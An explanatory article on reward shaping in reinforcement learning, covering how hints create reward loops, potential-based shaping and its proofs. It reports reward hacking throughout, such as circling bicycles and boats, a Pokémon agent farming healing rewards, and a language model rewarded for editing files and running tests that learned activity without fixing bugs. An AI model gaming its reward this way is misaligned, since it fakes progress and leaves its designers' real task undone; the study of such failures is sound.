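# Misleading heuristics and reward shaping in reinforcement learning

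## How heuristics guide a learning agent, and how they mislead it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to act so as to collect reward. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on (a game, a simulated vehicle, a software repository) is its environment. A designer defines the task by writing a base reward, a function that returns a number after each action. The agent starts without knowing which actions earn reward, and in many tasks almost none do. Designers therefore often add a heuristic, a hand-written or learned hint about which states or actions are good. Reward shaping adds the heuristic to the reward itself. This can make a hopeless learning problem manageable, but a bad heuristic can lead the agent to repeat the same actions without progress, or to perform worse than it would have with no heuristic.

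### States, returns and values

At each step the agent finds itself in a state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves it to a new state s′ and pays a reward r. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the odds of landing in each new state depend only on the current state and action, so the agent can ignore how it got there. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. A good policy earns a high return, which is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards discounted:

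G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward delayed by ten steps keeps about 35% of its weight at γ = 0.9 and about 90% at γ = 0.99.

The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy could act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

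*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates how the discount factor γ affects an agent's guidance with a corridor of three cells and an exit at each end, where only the lower exit gives a reward, of 1. With γ = 0, moving either up or down from the middle cell is worth nothing, because the reward is more than one step away. With γ = 1, both moves are worth 1, because an agent that goes up can always turn round later. The values favour one direction only when γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, for example, moving down is worth 0.9 and moving up about 0.73.

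A learning agent has to discover these values from experience. Q-learning, one of the standard methods, makes one correction after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a new one based on the latest step. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The learning rate α sets how much of the gap the agent closes in one update.

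If only reaching the goal gives a reward and every estimate starts at zero, the agent learns nothing until it first reaches the goal, because every correction is zero. The first success raises the value of only the last action before the goal. Each later success passes value back one more action, so a path of twenty steps needs twenty successes before its first action has a higher estimate than the alternatives. The agent also has to find the goal by luck the first time. If the path requires twenty correct choices in a row between two actions, an agent acting randomly succeeds about once in a million attempts.

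Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, defines the reward horizon as the delay between taking an action and being able to judge it accurately. In his experiments with a grid world and a walking machine, shortening that horizon sped up learning. Hints are useful because they let the agent judge an action sooner than the base reward would.

### Four places to put a hint

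*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a hand-written heuristic that Ng, Harada and Russell used in their 1999 experiments. In Klassen's grid world, the agent must cross to the far corner. Each step gives a reward of −1, and an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. A cell's heuristic value is the number of rows and columns still to cross, divided by 0.8 and made negative. A cell eight moves from the goal gets −10, a fair estimate of the total reward for the rest of the trip.

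A learned heuristic comes from data instead. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with a reward model, a network that had learned from human preferences and demonstrations how much reward to give at each moment. The network's criteria for reward are not written down as a formula, so people cannot find its mistakes by reading one.

Either sort of heuristic can be added to the reward. The agent then maximises r + F, where F is the shaping reward, for as long as F stays in place. More experience will not teach the agent to disregard F, because F is part of the reward it is learning to maximise.

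The designer can instead use the hint as the starting value estimate, rather than zeros. Experience then corrects the hint's mistakes. If the hint put a cell at −10 and trips from there keep returning −14, the estimate drifts towards −14. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, and Murphy both note that, at least for agents that store a separate value for every state, this has the same effect as a shaping reward based on changes in a potential.

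A third way a heuristic can guide an agent is by influencing which actions it tries during exploration. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would never find out that a low estimate was wrong, so most methods choose partly at random. The ε-greedy rule picks a random action with small probability ε, while the softmax rule gives every action a probability that rises with its Q-value. A heuristic can make some actions more likely under either rule. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) describes a strict version, in which a person limits the agent to a few suggested actions. Q-learning's estimates still move toward the right values under biased exploration if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, because the update uses the best next action whether or not the agent takes it. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the next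 action the agent actually takes, so a bias in exploration affects its estimates while the bias lasts.

Finally, a hint can shorten the planning horizon. The agent adds up rewards for only k steps and lets the heuristic h stand in for everything afterwards:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏh(sₖ)

Chess programs have long worked this way, searching some moves ahead and then scoring the position. If h is exactly right, the agent loses nothing by looking only one step ahead. If h is wrong, looking k steps ahead gives its error a weight of γᵏ in the sum, so looking further ahead reduces its effect but requires more computation or more experience.

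The harm a wrong guess does therefore depends heavily on where the designer puts it. The reward is the riskiest place, and also the one designers choose most naturally. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) quotes a passage from Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook that warns against rewarding subgoals, because the agent might find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal.

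### The bicycle and the soccer robot

The founding example dates from the same year. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used a version of Sarsa to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. A beginner falls off long before covering that distance, so the agent would almost never earn a reward for arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal, but in their first experiments they "did not punish it for driving away from it" (quoted in Klassen).

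The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the half of each lap when the bicycle was heading toward the goal, and received no penalty on the half when it was heading away. After a full lap it was back where it had started and could earn the same reward again. Randløv and Alstrøm also remarked that circles of a certain radius are very stable on a bicycle, so circling solved the balancing problem too.

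Many later accounts of the bicycle experiment are slightly wrong. Marklund and colleagues say the bicycle circled the goal, and Parr describes a bonus for balancing instead of one for progress. I think the original is more instructive only because it is starker, since the agent found a way to keep collecting reward without going near the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm did eventually get their bicycle to the goal, though according to Laud they had to tune the shaping function by hand to find a workable balance between staying upright and steering.

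Ng, Harada and Russell reported the companion case in 1999, and Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) retell it in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*. A soccer-playing robot that received reward for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. Rewarding touches is sensible, since a player can't score without touching the ball. But each new touch earned another reward, and the quickest way to touch the ball again is to break contact for an instant. According to Parr, the accumulated rewards for touching outweighed the reward for scoring, and the two are hard to balance by adjusting their sizes.

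Hints can guide a learner without misleading it if the credit they give is capped. Andre and Teller, in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, built a simulated soccer team for the 1998 RoboCup competition by evolutionary search, which breeds and selects whole programs and uses no step-by-step reward. But success was still rare. They wrote that scoring even once is a needle-in-a-haystack problem, so they also gave credit for getting near the ball and for kicking it. They capped each of these scores for the game and scaled them so that every item on the list outweighed all the lesser ones combined, which meant that no amount of kicking could earn as much as a goal.

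A similar problem has since appeared in language-model training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes runs in which a model had to fix software bugs and earned reward only for a working fix. The training method compared several attempts at the same bug, so when every attempt failed and scored zero, there was no difference to learn from. Extra points for editing a file, running the tests or producing a set of changes made the scores differ and allowed learning to continue. But they rewarded these actions whether or not they helped fix the bug, and the model learned activity rather than repair. The book stops short of saying that shaping backfired, because a real fix was beyond this model from the start and the extra points did supply the missing learning signal.

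### Three kinds of damage

The worst outcome is that the hint changes the best policy. The soccer robot's learning algorithm worked correctly. If touching the ball earns reward often enough, vibrating gives the highest return, and a better algorithm would only have found it sooner. Sometimes the agent fails to finish the task instead of visibly looping. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe how Ibarz's learned reward model rewarded the agent for being at the top of the ladder, presumably because people judged it a promising position. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely, since collecting the key would have ended that reward.

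Marklund and colleagues reduce the problem to three states: a waiting state that the agent rarely manages to leave, a halfway state with a reward of −1 per step, and a goal that gives a large reward and then returns the agent to the waiting state. Suppose the reward function gives the halfway state even slight credit for the prospect of reaching the goal. If the goal's reward is large enough and the goal is hard enough to revisit, the best policy under that function is to stay at the halfway state forever. This policy earns a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst possible result in this world.

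In other cases the intended behaviour still earns the most reward, but the agent never finds it. It settles in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although a much better one exists. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019), a collection of solutions to a competition in controlling a simulated skeleton, includes a likely example in which one team's agents stood still even though moving at the correct speed earned more reward. This was probably because a first clumsy step ends in a fall, which earns less than standing. The team multiplied the penalty for not moving by eight, which made the reward for standing still slightly negative.

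The trap in that competition came from its own reward, but a heuristic can trap an agent in the same way. A heuristic based on straight-line distance will keep an agent stuck against a wall if the only way around it first leads away from the goal. An agent will also get stuck if its initial value for the right action is far too low and it explores so little that it never tries that action.

The mildest harm from a misleading heuristic is lost time. Parr points out that a terrible shaping function can slow convergence and waste exploration even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. Value iteration, which computes values by sweeping repeatedly over all states of a fully known environment, illustrates how much time a heuristic can save or waste. Each sweep reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. With γ = 0.99, reducing an initial error of 10 to 1 takes at most about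 230 sweeps. That bound doubles if a hint starts the values off by 100, while a perfect hint makes the sweeps unnecessary.

The right remedy depends on whether the heuristic has hindered the agent's search or changed which policy is best. More exploration may free an agent from a local optimum and will eventually make up for a merely unhelpful hint. But if the shaped reward has made a loop the best policy, more exploration helps the agent find the loop. A designer who can write down the intended behaviour, even crudely, can tell the two cases apart by scoring that behaviour under the shaped reward. The fault lies in the search if it earns more than the agent's current behaviour, and in the reward if it earns less.

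### When the base reward is wrong

Reward hacking is the broader term for earning high reward by behaviour that defeats the designer's purpose, and it can happen without a heuristic. In the best-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* traces this to the peculiarities of the game's own reward. Marklund and colleagues group the boat with the bicycle, since the targets along the course were there to encourage progress. Both descriptions are reasonable, because one designer may add a reward as a hint and the next may inherit it as the task.

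Skalse and colleagues (2022), as summarised in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), call a proxy reward unhackable only if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. A shaped reward is a proxy for the base reward, which is itself a proxy for what the designer wants. Each added shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of language-model training.

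Policy invariance means that adding a shaping reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged, so it does not correct flaws in the base reward. If someone had given the racing boat a hint with this property, circling would still have been the best policy, and a good hint would have helped the agent discover it faster.

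## Testing whether a loop pays more than finishing

A designer can often calculate before training whether a shaped reward makes looping the best policy. To do this, the designer looks for a positive reward cycle, a sequence of states that the agent can repeat and that earns net reward on every lap. Such a cycle does no harm as long as finishing the task is worth more, so the designer has to estimate both values.

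Most loops come from actions that undo each other, such as stepping forward and back, picking up and dropping an object, or losing and regaining health. Others depend on parts of the environment that reset, such as reappearing targets. A lap is repeatable only if it restores everything that affects later rewards. An agent that returns to the same square after using up a one-time bonus is in a different state, and its second lap will yield less reward than its first.

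For a lap of n steps, the designer adds up the discounted rewards:

C = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

The second lap pays the same amount n steps later, so it counts for γⁿC, the third for γ²ⁿC, and so on. The whole series adds up to

value of looping forever = C / (1 − γⁿ)

Looping forever is better than finishing if its return, C / (1 − γⁿ), exceeds F, the return from finishing, counted from the same state and with the shaping rewards included. This test also covers agents that circle for a while and then finish. One lap followed by finishing is worth C + γⁿF, which exceeds F exactly when C / (1 − γⁿ) exceeds F. The agent faces the same choice after each lap, so if one lap is worth taking, so is the next.

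When γ is close to 1, one can roughly estimate the loop's discounted return mentally by dividing its average reward per step by 1 − γ.

### A corridor with a paying loop

Suppose an agent is one step from a goal worth 10. It gets +1 for each step toward the goal and 0 for each step away. Finishing at once is worth 11. The agent can also step back and forward repeatedly. Each two-step lap gives rewards of 0 and then 1, so its discounted reward is C = γ, and looping forever is worth γ/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.9 that is 4.74, so finishing is better. At γ = 0.99 it is 49.75, so the best policy is to loop forever. Looping and finishing are worth the same at γ ≈ 0.956.

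An agent that starts further back will walk almost to the goal before it begins to shuttle, because every step forward earns a reward of 1, while shuttling earns 1 every other step. The state to test is therefore the last one before the episode ends and the rewards stop, since a test at the starting square could miss the problem.

The table shows what various changes do to the comparison, with γ = 0.99 except where stated.

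| Change to the corridor | Looping forever | Finishing at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.75 | 11 |
| γ = 0.9 | 4.74 | 11 |
| Goal worth 50 instead of 10 | 49.75 | 51 |
| Every step costs 0.4 | 9.75 | 10.6 |
| Each lap has a 10% chance of ending the episode | 8.40 | 11 |
| Episode stops after 25 steps | 10.66 | 11 |
| Each step away costs 1 | −0.50 | 11 |

Increasing the goal reward is the most obvious repair, but it is fragile because the loop's value grows without limit as γ approaches 1. A goal worth 50 is just enough at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 0.999 it would need to be worth about 499. Designers do change γ late in a project. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) tried values from 0.99 to 0.9995 while tuning their agent. Over that range, the value of the corridor's loop rises from about 50 to about 1,000, so anyone who tunes γ has to repeat the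 test.

A penalty on each step directly lowers the return from looping. In this example, about 0.39 per step is enough to make the loop not worthwhile, and 0.5 is enough at every γ below 1, because each lap takes two steps to earn one bonus of 1.

A time limit doesn't reliably prevent looping, because it caps how long the agent can loop without removing the incentive. With a limit of 25 steps or fewer, shuttling until time runs out gives a lower return than finishing at once. But with a limit of 25, an agent that can observe the current time step can get a higher return than either, 19.3, by shuttling for 24 steps and finishing on the last one.

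The limit matters most when there is no discounting. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* notes that γ is commonly set to 1 in language-model training because every response has a finite length. With γ = 1, the formula divides by zero. Any loop with a positive reward per lap will then yield more than reaching any goal if the response can be long enough, and only the maximum response length bounds the loop's total reward.

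### Bonuses that create loops

The corridor example rewards progress without penalizing retreat, as the bicycle example did. This mistake is harder to spot when progress isn't measured by distance. In *Pokémon Red*, a 1996 Game Boy game, the player walks between towns and fights battles with a team of creatures. Pleines and colleagues gave their agent a reward of 2 for each story event or trainer battle it completed and 0.005 for each new map square. They also rewarded healing, at 2.5 times the fraction of full health that each creature regained, with no penalty for losing health. Restoring one creature from zero to full health therefore earned 2.5, more than a story event.

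When the agent started with the creature Bulbasaur, it learned to fight nearly endless battles against wild Zubats in a cave. Both creatures have a move that drains the opponent's health into their own, so both kept recovering and the agent kept collecting the reward for healing. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to a healing centre for one more reward. These agents healed about 399 times per episode and never reached Cerulean City, on the far side of the cave. Without the healing reward, agents healed about 9 times per episode and reached the city in 26% of episodes. Each episode had a time limit of at least 10,240 steps. At the agent's γ of 0.997, rewards more than a few hundred steps away count for little, so the limit could hardly affect the choice between looping and finishing.

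The same reward function did little harm to agents that started with Squirtle. They mostly avoided the loop, and 85% of their episodes reached Cerulean City. Removing the healing reward raised that to 91% but cut victories over the city's gym leader from 27% to 7%. Without the reward, agents stopped visiting the healing centres, which also serve as respawn points, so they had to walk back from the start of the game after each defeat. The Bulbasaur result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller differences could be, because results varied considerably between the five training runs in each setting.

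An opponent's recovery can create a reward loop, just as the agent's own retreat can. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, includes Mikayel Samvelyan's account of agents that fought small battles in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. The agents earned reward for damaging enemy health or shields, and one race's shields grow back. The agents let those units' shields recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the units.

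An agent can collect a bonus for each step, or for staying alive, without moving. If it never finishes, a bonus of b per step is worth b/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.12 per step is worth 12, more than the corridor's return of 11.

Designers can add such a bonus by accident. A well-studied example is generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a network learns to estimate the probability D that an action came from an expert rather than the agent. The agent earns reward for actions that pass as the expert's. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so it never penalizes an extra step. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) worked through an example in which the expert moves from a first state to a second and then to the goal. An agent can instead go back from the second state to the first and repeat the opening move. At γ =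 0.99, this detour earns less than going straight to the goal only if the reward for the opening move is less than about 2% of the reward for the final move. They calculated that a fully trained network would put that figure at about 63%, so the detour would earn more.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, simplified the problem further with an idealised reward that gives a fixed amount for every action that matches the expert's and nothing for any other. This is the same as the corridor when reaching the goal earns nothing beyond the last progress bonus, and looping earns more than finishing once γ exceeds 0.618. They then trained agents with the always-positive formula in five small grid worlds. The agents completed the task in 3% of episodes in the simplest world and in none in the other four, and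 their episodes ran to the time limit.

A survival bonus suits tasks where the goal is to survive. Kostrikov and colleagues gave a simulated one-legged hopping robot a constant positive reward from an untrained network. The reward contained no information about the expert, yet the robot still reached about a third of the expert's score.

Loops also arise when the agent can collect a checkpoint more than once. The boat in OpenAI's 2016 experiment found a lagoon with three targets and timed its circle to hit each one just as it reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored 20% higher than human players on average, and higher than it could have by completing the course normally. The time a target takes to reappear matters as much as its reward. If the boat had to wait twice as long for the same three targets, the loop would be worth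 roughly half as much. Whether a reward function is safe can also depend on the course. Dharna and colleagues argue that a slightly different layout of targets, or a track with no lagoon, would probably have prevented the circling.

The repeatable reward doesn't have to come from an object. Dharna and colleagues recount that Peter Whidden rewarded an earlier *Pokémon Red* agent for reaching screens unlike any it had stored. The starting town's animated water, flowers and walking people kept combining into screens that counted as new, so the agent stayed there. Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold for novelty. In a 2021 competition on the dungeon game *NetHack*, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points instead of descending.

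Pleines and colleagues avoided the flower problem by rewarding each map square only once per episode, so a second lap earned nothing more. A bonus that can't be collected by looping can still distract agents from the task. When the team multiplied this reward by ten, only 4% of episodes got past the first gym leader, because the agents skipped battles and menus to save steps for walking.

Agents sometimes repeat a loop that isn't rewarded. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to gather wood and metal and combine them into an axe. The agent kept picking up the metal and dropping it until time ran out, although only the first pickup earned a reward and dropping carried a penalty of 100. They attribute this to the biasing effect of the shaped reward. But the agent would have earned more by standing still, so the loop can't have been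 the best policy, and the failure must have come at least partly from the learning.

### How far the recorded cases go

These cases show that shaped rewards can produce loops, but not how often they do. Dharna and colleagues chose theirs because they were surprising, and nobody has counted the projects in which a similar bonus worked. Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026), in *PokeRL*, say that *Pokémon Red* agents often degenerate into action loops and menu spam, and they built several layers of protection against both, but "often" is not a rate. Pleines and colleagues come closer to giving one, though only for one reward function in one game. In three of their other settings, in at least one training run in five, the agent farmed healing rewards near the starting town, where the player's mother restores the team for free.

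Case reports also tend to omit the numbers needed for the test. Whidden says the novelty rewards in town were "much easier to farm" than those from travelling to the next town. This could mean that staying was the best policy, or that the agent never explored far enough to find a better one. The boat is a clearer case only because OpenAI published how its score compared with the score for finishing the course.

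### When penalties make quitting the best choice

A step cost makes loops less attractive, but it also makes every way of ending the episode more attractive. Without the progress bonus, the corridor could have the goal 20 steps ahead of the agent and, one step behind it, a pit that ends the episode with no reward. With a cost of 0.5 per step and γ = 0.99, walking to the goal is worth −0.84 and jumping into the pit is worth −0.5, so the agent jumps. At a cost of 0.4, the walk is worth 0.98 and the agent goes to the goal.

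Both this failure and the survival bonus depend on counting all reward after an episode ends as zero, a convention that designers seldom write down. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change how policies rank, because every policy gains equally. If the task can end, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) derives the same result for an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly. Shifting the range of the agent's rewards can make it seek its own end instead of avoiding it, because the value of ending stays at zero.

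Jena and colleagues tested this with another common imitation formula, log D, which is never positive. They first froze the network so that every step cost the same and the reward carried no information about the expert. In an empty room whose only exit was the goal, the agent still succeeded every time. In a room with four doors, where opening any door ended the episode but only the red one counted as success, the agent went to the nearest one. They report a 25% success rate, as expected by chance, though their results table gives 38%. In a third world, the agent had to open a red door and then a blue one, and opening the blue door ended the episode. It never completed the task. With a trained network and the same formula, the agent succeeded 83% to 93% of the time in the three worlds where an episode could end without success.

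Jena and colleagues' remedy is a reward that can be positive or negative, log D − log(1 − D), so that a wrong move loses about as much reward as a right one gains. A lap of one wrong move and one right one is then worth −1 + γ in the corridor's units, which is negative at any γ below 1. This reward raised success in those three worlds to between 91% and 97%. Kostrikov and colleagues had already criticised the formula because the network easily distinguishes a clumsy agent from an expert early in training, so nearly all the rewards are negative and the agent learns to end episodes quickly. The two findings are compatible, since Jena and colleagues tested tasks with a goal to reach, while the criticism concerns tasks in which the agent should keep going. Jena and colleagues' proof also assumes a network that already classifies every action correctly.

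A designer can check an implementation for either bias with two tasks from *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for algorithms that learn rewards or imitate experts. In both tasks, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task, so the agent should stay, and −1 in the other, so it should leave. An algorithm with a built-in bias does well on one task and badly on the other, so running only one can make a faulty algorithm look excellent.

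Language-model agents have a version of this failure in which the agent stops acting. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call it the inaction trap. They trained agents on tasks such as system administration, with penalties for bad moves like issuing a destructive command. When they used the penalties without a reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every training run. The risk remains in a milder form when a completion reward exists but the task is too hard. If every attempt fails, only the penalties distinguish one attempt from another, and the agent can avoid them all by doing nothing.

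Li and Shi therefore advise penalising specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress, because the easiest way for an agent to avoid unproductive steps is to do nothing. They also keep the completion reward as the main signal and add a small credit for the correct alternative to each penalised action. On a benchmark of real command-line tasks, combining penalties for harmful commands with the completion reward cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13, so the agent had not become passive. But it solved only about one task in ten with or without the penalties, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would slow down an agent that usually succeeds.

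## Writing the bonus as a change in potential

The corridor's loop pays because the agent earns a point for each step forward and doesn't give it back when it steps away. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell published a general remedy. The designer assigns every state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising that state is, and rewards the agent only for changes in it:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. The agent receives a reward for moving to a more promising state and a penalty of roughly the same size for moving back. The potential can be almost any function of the state, including a crude or mistaken one.

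Under the theorem, adding a shaping reward of this form never changes which policies are best, whatever the environment and base reward. For any shaping reward of another form, there is some environment and base reward where adding it changes the best policy. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had already shown the first part of the theorem in 1975. Ng, Harada and Russell added the proof of the second.

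### Why the bonuses cancel

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The γΦ(s₁) terms in the first and second brackets cancel, as do the γ²Φ(s₂) terms in the second and third, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After n steps the total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), whichever states the agent visited in between.

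If the path never ends, γⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total becomes −Φ(s₀). A path that ends gives the same total if the final state has zero potential. The agent can't choose where it starts, so it can't change this total. Randomness in the environment doesn't change it either, because every path from s₀ gives the same total, so their average is the same too.

Every policy's value therefore falls by the same amount in a given state:

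V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The primes mark values in the task with shaping. If two actions are worth 7 and 5 in a state with a potential of 3, shaping changes their values to 4 and 2. The first action is still better by 2.

Klassen presents another proof, which works on the Q-values of the best policy directly. They satisfy the Bellman equation, in which E stands for the average over possible next states:

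Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and both adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the reward r + F, with Q − Φ in place of Q. So Q − Φ must be the best policy's Q-values in the shaped task.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, prove that shaping of this kind preserves the whole ranking of policies, not just the best policy. A policy whose return is 2 below the best under the shaped reward is also 2 below the best under the base reward. This is useful because training usually ends with a good policy rather than a perfect one.

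### The corridor with a potential

In the corridor, a natural potential is the distance to the goal with a minus sign. The goal then has a potential of 0, the cell next to it −1 and the cell behind that −2. With γ = 0.99, the agent next to the goal faces these shaping rewards:

- stepping back: 0.99 × (−2) + 1 = −0.98
- stepping forward again: 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = 1.01
- stepping onto the goal: 0.99 × 0 + 1 = 1

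The table compares the old bonus of 1 per forward step with the change in potential. All amounts are discounted totals, counted from the cell next to the goal.

| What the agent does | Base reward | Bonus of 1 per forward step | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes at once | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Steps back and forward once, then finishes | 9.80 | 1.97 | 1 |
| Loops forever | 0 | 49.75 | 1 |

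Under the potential, all three policies collect exactly 1 from shaping, so their returns differ only in how much they get from the goal's reward of 10. Delay lowers the agent's return by 0.20, just as it would without shaping. Any positive goal reward is now enough to make reaching the goal soonest the best policy, at any γ between 0 and 1.

Each lap still earns a small positive total: −0.98 + 0.99 × 1.01 = 0.0199. By definition this is a positive reward cycle, so a designer who searched for laps with a positive total would raise a false alarm. The full test is to divide the lap's total by 1 − γ², which is also 0.0199, giving a value of 1 for looping forever. Any lap of n steps from state s earns −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s), and dividing by 1 − γⁿ leaves −Φ(s), which is what every other policy collects too.

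### Loops without discounting

When γ = 1, the shaping rewards around a loop add up to exactly zero, because the agent returns to the potential it started with. Klassen's slides show this with a simplified bicycle that moves along a row of four positions, with the goal beyond the last one. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If each forward move also gets a bonus of 3, going forward earns 2 and going back loses 1. Moving forward and back therefore earns 1, and repeating this enough times earns more than reaching the goal. If the four positions instead have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, going forward still earns 2 but going back loses 4, so the pair of moves loses 2, the same as without a bonus. The theorem for γ = 1 also assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state.

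In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) train agents that inspect images and use tools, while a checking program tracks how much of the task the agent has established, as a number from 0 to 1. A progress reward F(x, y) depends only on the progress x before a step and the progress y after it. They call such a reward loop-neutral if it adds up to zero over every sequence of steps that returns to its starting level of progress. They prove that the only loop-neutral progress rewards are differences of potentials.

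The theorem states that F is loop-neutral if and only if F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x) for some function h. If F has that form, the terms cancel around any loop. To prove the converse, suppose F is loop-neutral and let h(x) be F(0, x), the reward for going from no progress to x in one step. Three short loops are enough:

- Staying at 0 must earn nothing, so F(0, 0) = 0.
- Going from 0 to x and back must earn nothing, so F(x, 0) = −h(x).
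- Going from 0 to x, then to y, then back to 0 must earn nothing, so h(x) + F(x, y) − h(y) = 0.

Rearranging the last equation gives F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x). The proof uses only loops of at most three steps, so if a progress reward is not a difference of potentials, some loop of at most three steps must have a nonzero total reward.

A reward equal to the agent's current progress, given at every step, fails this test. An agent can earn it by holding still, which is easy to overlook because the reward looks like a measure of how well the agent is doing. Consider a task of five equal parts, the last of which is giving the answer, with a limit of ten steps. An agent that completes four parts on the first step and then waits receives 0.8 ten times, for a total of 8. An agent that progresses evenly and answers on the tenth step receives 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1, which is 5.5. If the reward is the change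 in progress instead, the agent that waits receives a total of 0.8 and the one that answers receives 1. Chen and colleagues show that the advantage of waiting grows with the length of the episode, and agents in their training runs also did better when rewarded for the change.

Cancellation also limits the harm from errors in measuring progress. Suppose the checking program's measurement is off by up to ε at each step. If the agent is rewarded for changes in progress, the total reward over an episode is off by at most 2ε, because all the errors between the first and last measurements cancel. If it is rewarded for its current level of progress, the reward can be off by ε at every step, so the total error can grow with the length of the episode.

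### Discounting and the gradient view

With discounting, "every loop earns nothing" is no longer the right condition, as the corridor's 0.0199 per lap shows. Jenner and colleagues find the right condition by treating the shaping reward as a gradient, the rate at which a quantity such as height changes from place to place. The work a hiker does against gravity depends only on the heights at the start and end of the walk, and physicists call a force with this property conservative. A potential-based shaping reward behaves the same way, except that each step multiplies the new state's potential by γ.

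Because of that extra factor, the number of steps matters. Two finite paths are sure to have the same total shaping reward only if they share a start, an end and a length. A shaping reward is conservative if all infinite paths from the same state have the same discounted total.

A short argument shows that any such reward must be a change in potential. Let the potential of s be the total bonus from s onwards, with a minus sign. It doesn't matter which path one uses to calculate the total, because all of them agree. The total from s is the bonus for the first step plus γ times the total from s′, so

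−Φ(s) = F(s, s′) − γΦ(s′)

which rearranges to F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A survival bonus is harmless in a task that never ends because it can be written as a change in potential. At γ = 0.99, for example, a bonus of 0.12 per step corresponds to a potential of −12 in every state.

Jenner and colleagues also derive a check that compares pairs of two-step routes with the same start and end states. If the discounted totals agree for every such pair, the reward is a change in potential, provided that any two moves out of a state can lead to a common state one move later. The corridor's original bonus fails this check. From a cell two steps from the goal, going forward and then back earns 1, while going back and then forward earns 0.99. With the potential-based bonus, both routes earn 0.0398.

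The guarantee also requires a bounded potential, meaning one that stays between fixed limits. Any potential is bounded when the number of states is finite. For an endless corridor with cells numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, a designer could choose the potential 1/γⁿ for cell n, which grows without limit. Every step outward then gives a bonus of exactly zero, while staying in cell 0 gives −(1 − γ) per step, or −1 in total after discounting. The bonus therefore favours walking outward forever over staying in cell 0, even though it has the right formula.

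### Why no other form is safe everywhere

Every other form of bonus can fail. If a shaping reward F is not a change in any bounded potential, then two infinite paths from some state must have different total bonuses. Jenner and colleagues construct an environment in which the agent can follow either path, so some policies collect more bonus than others.

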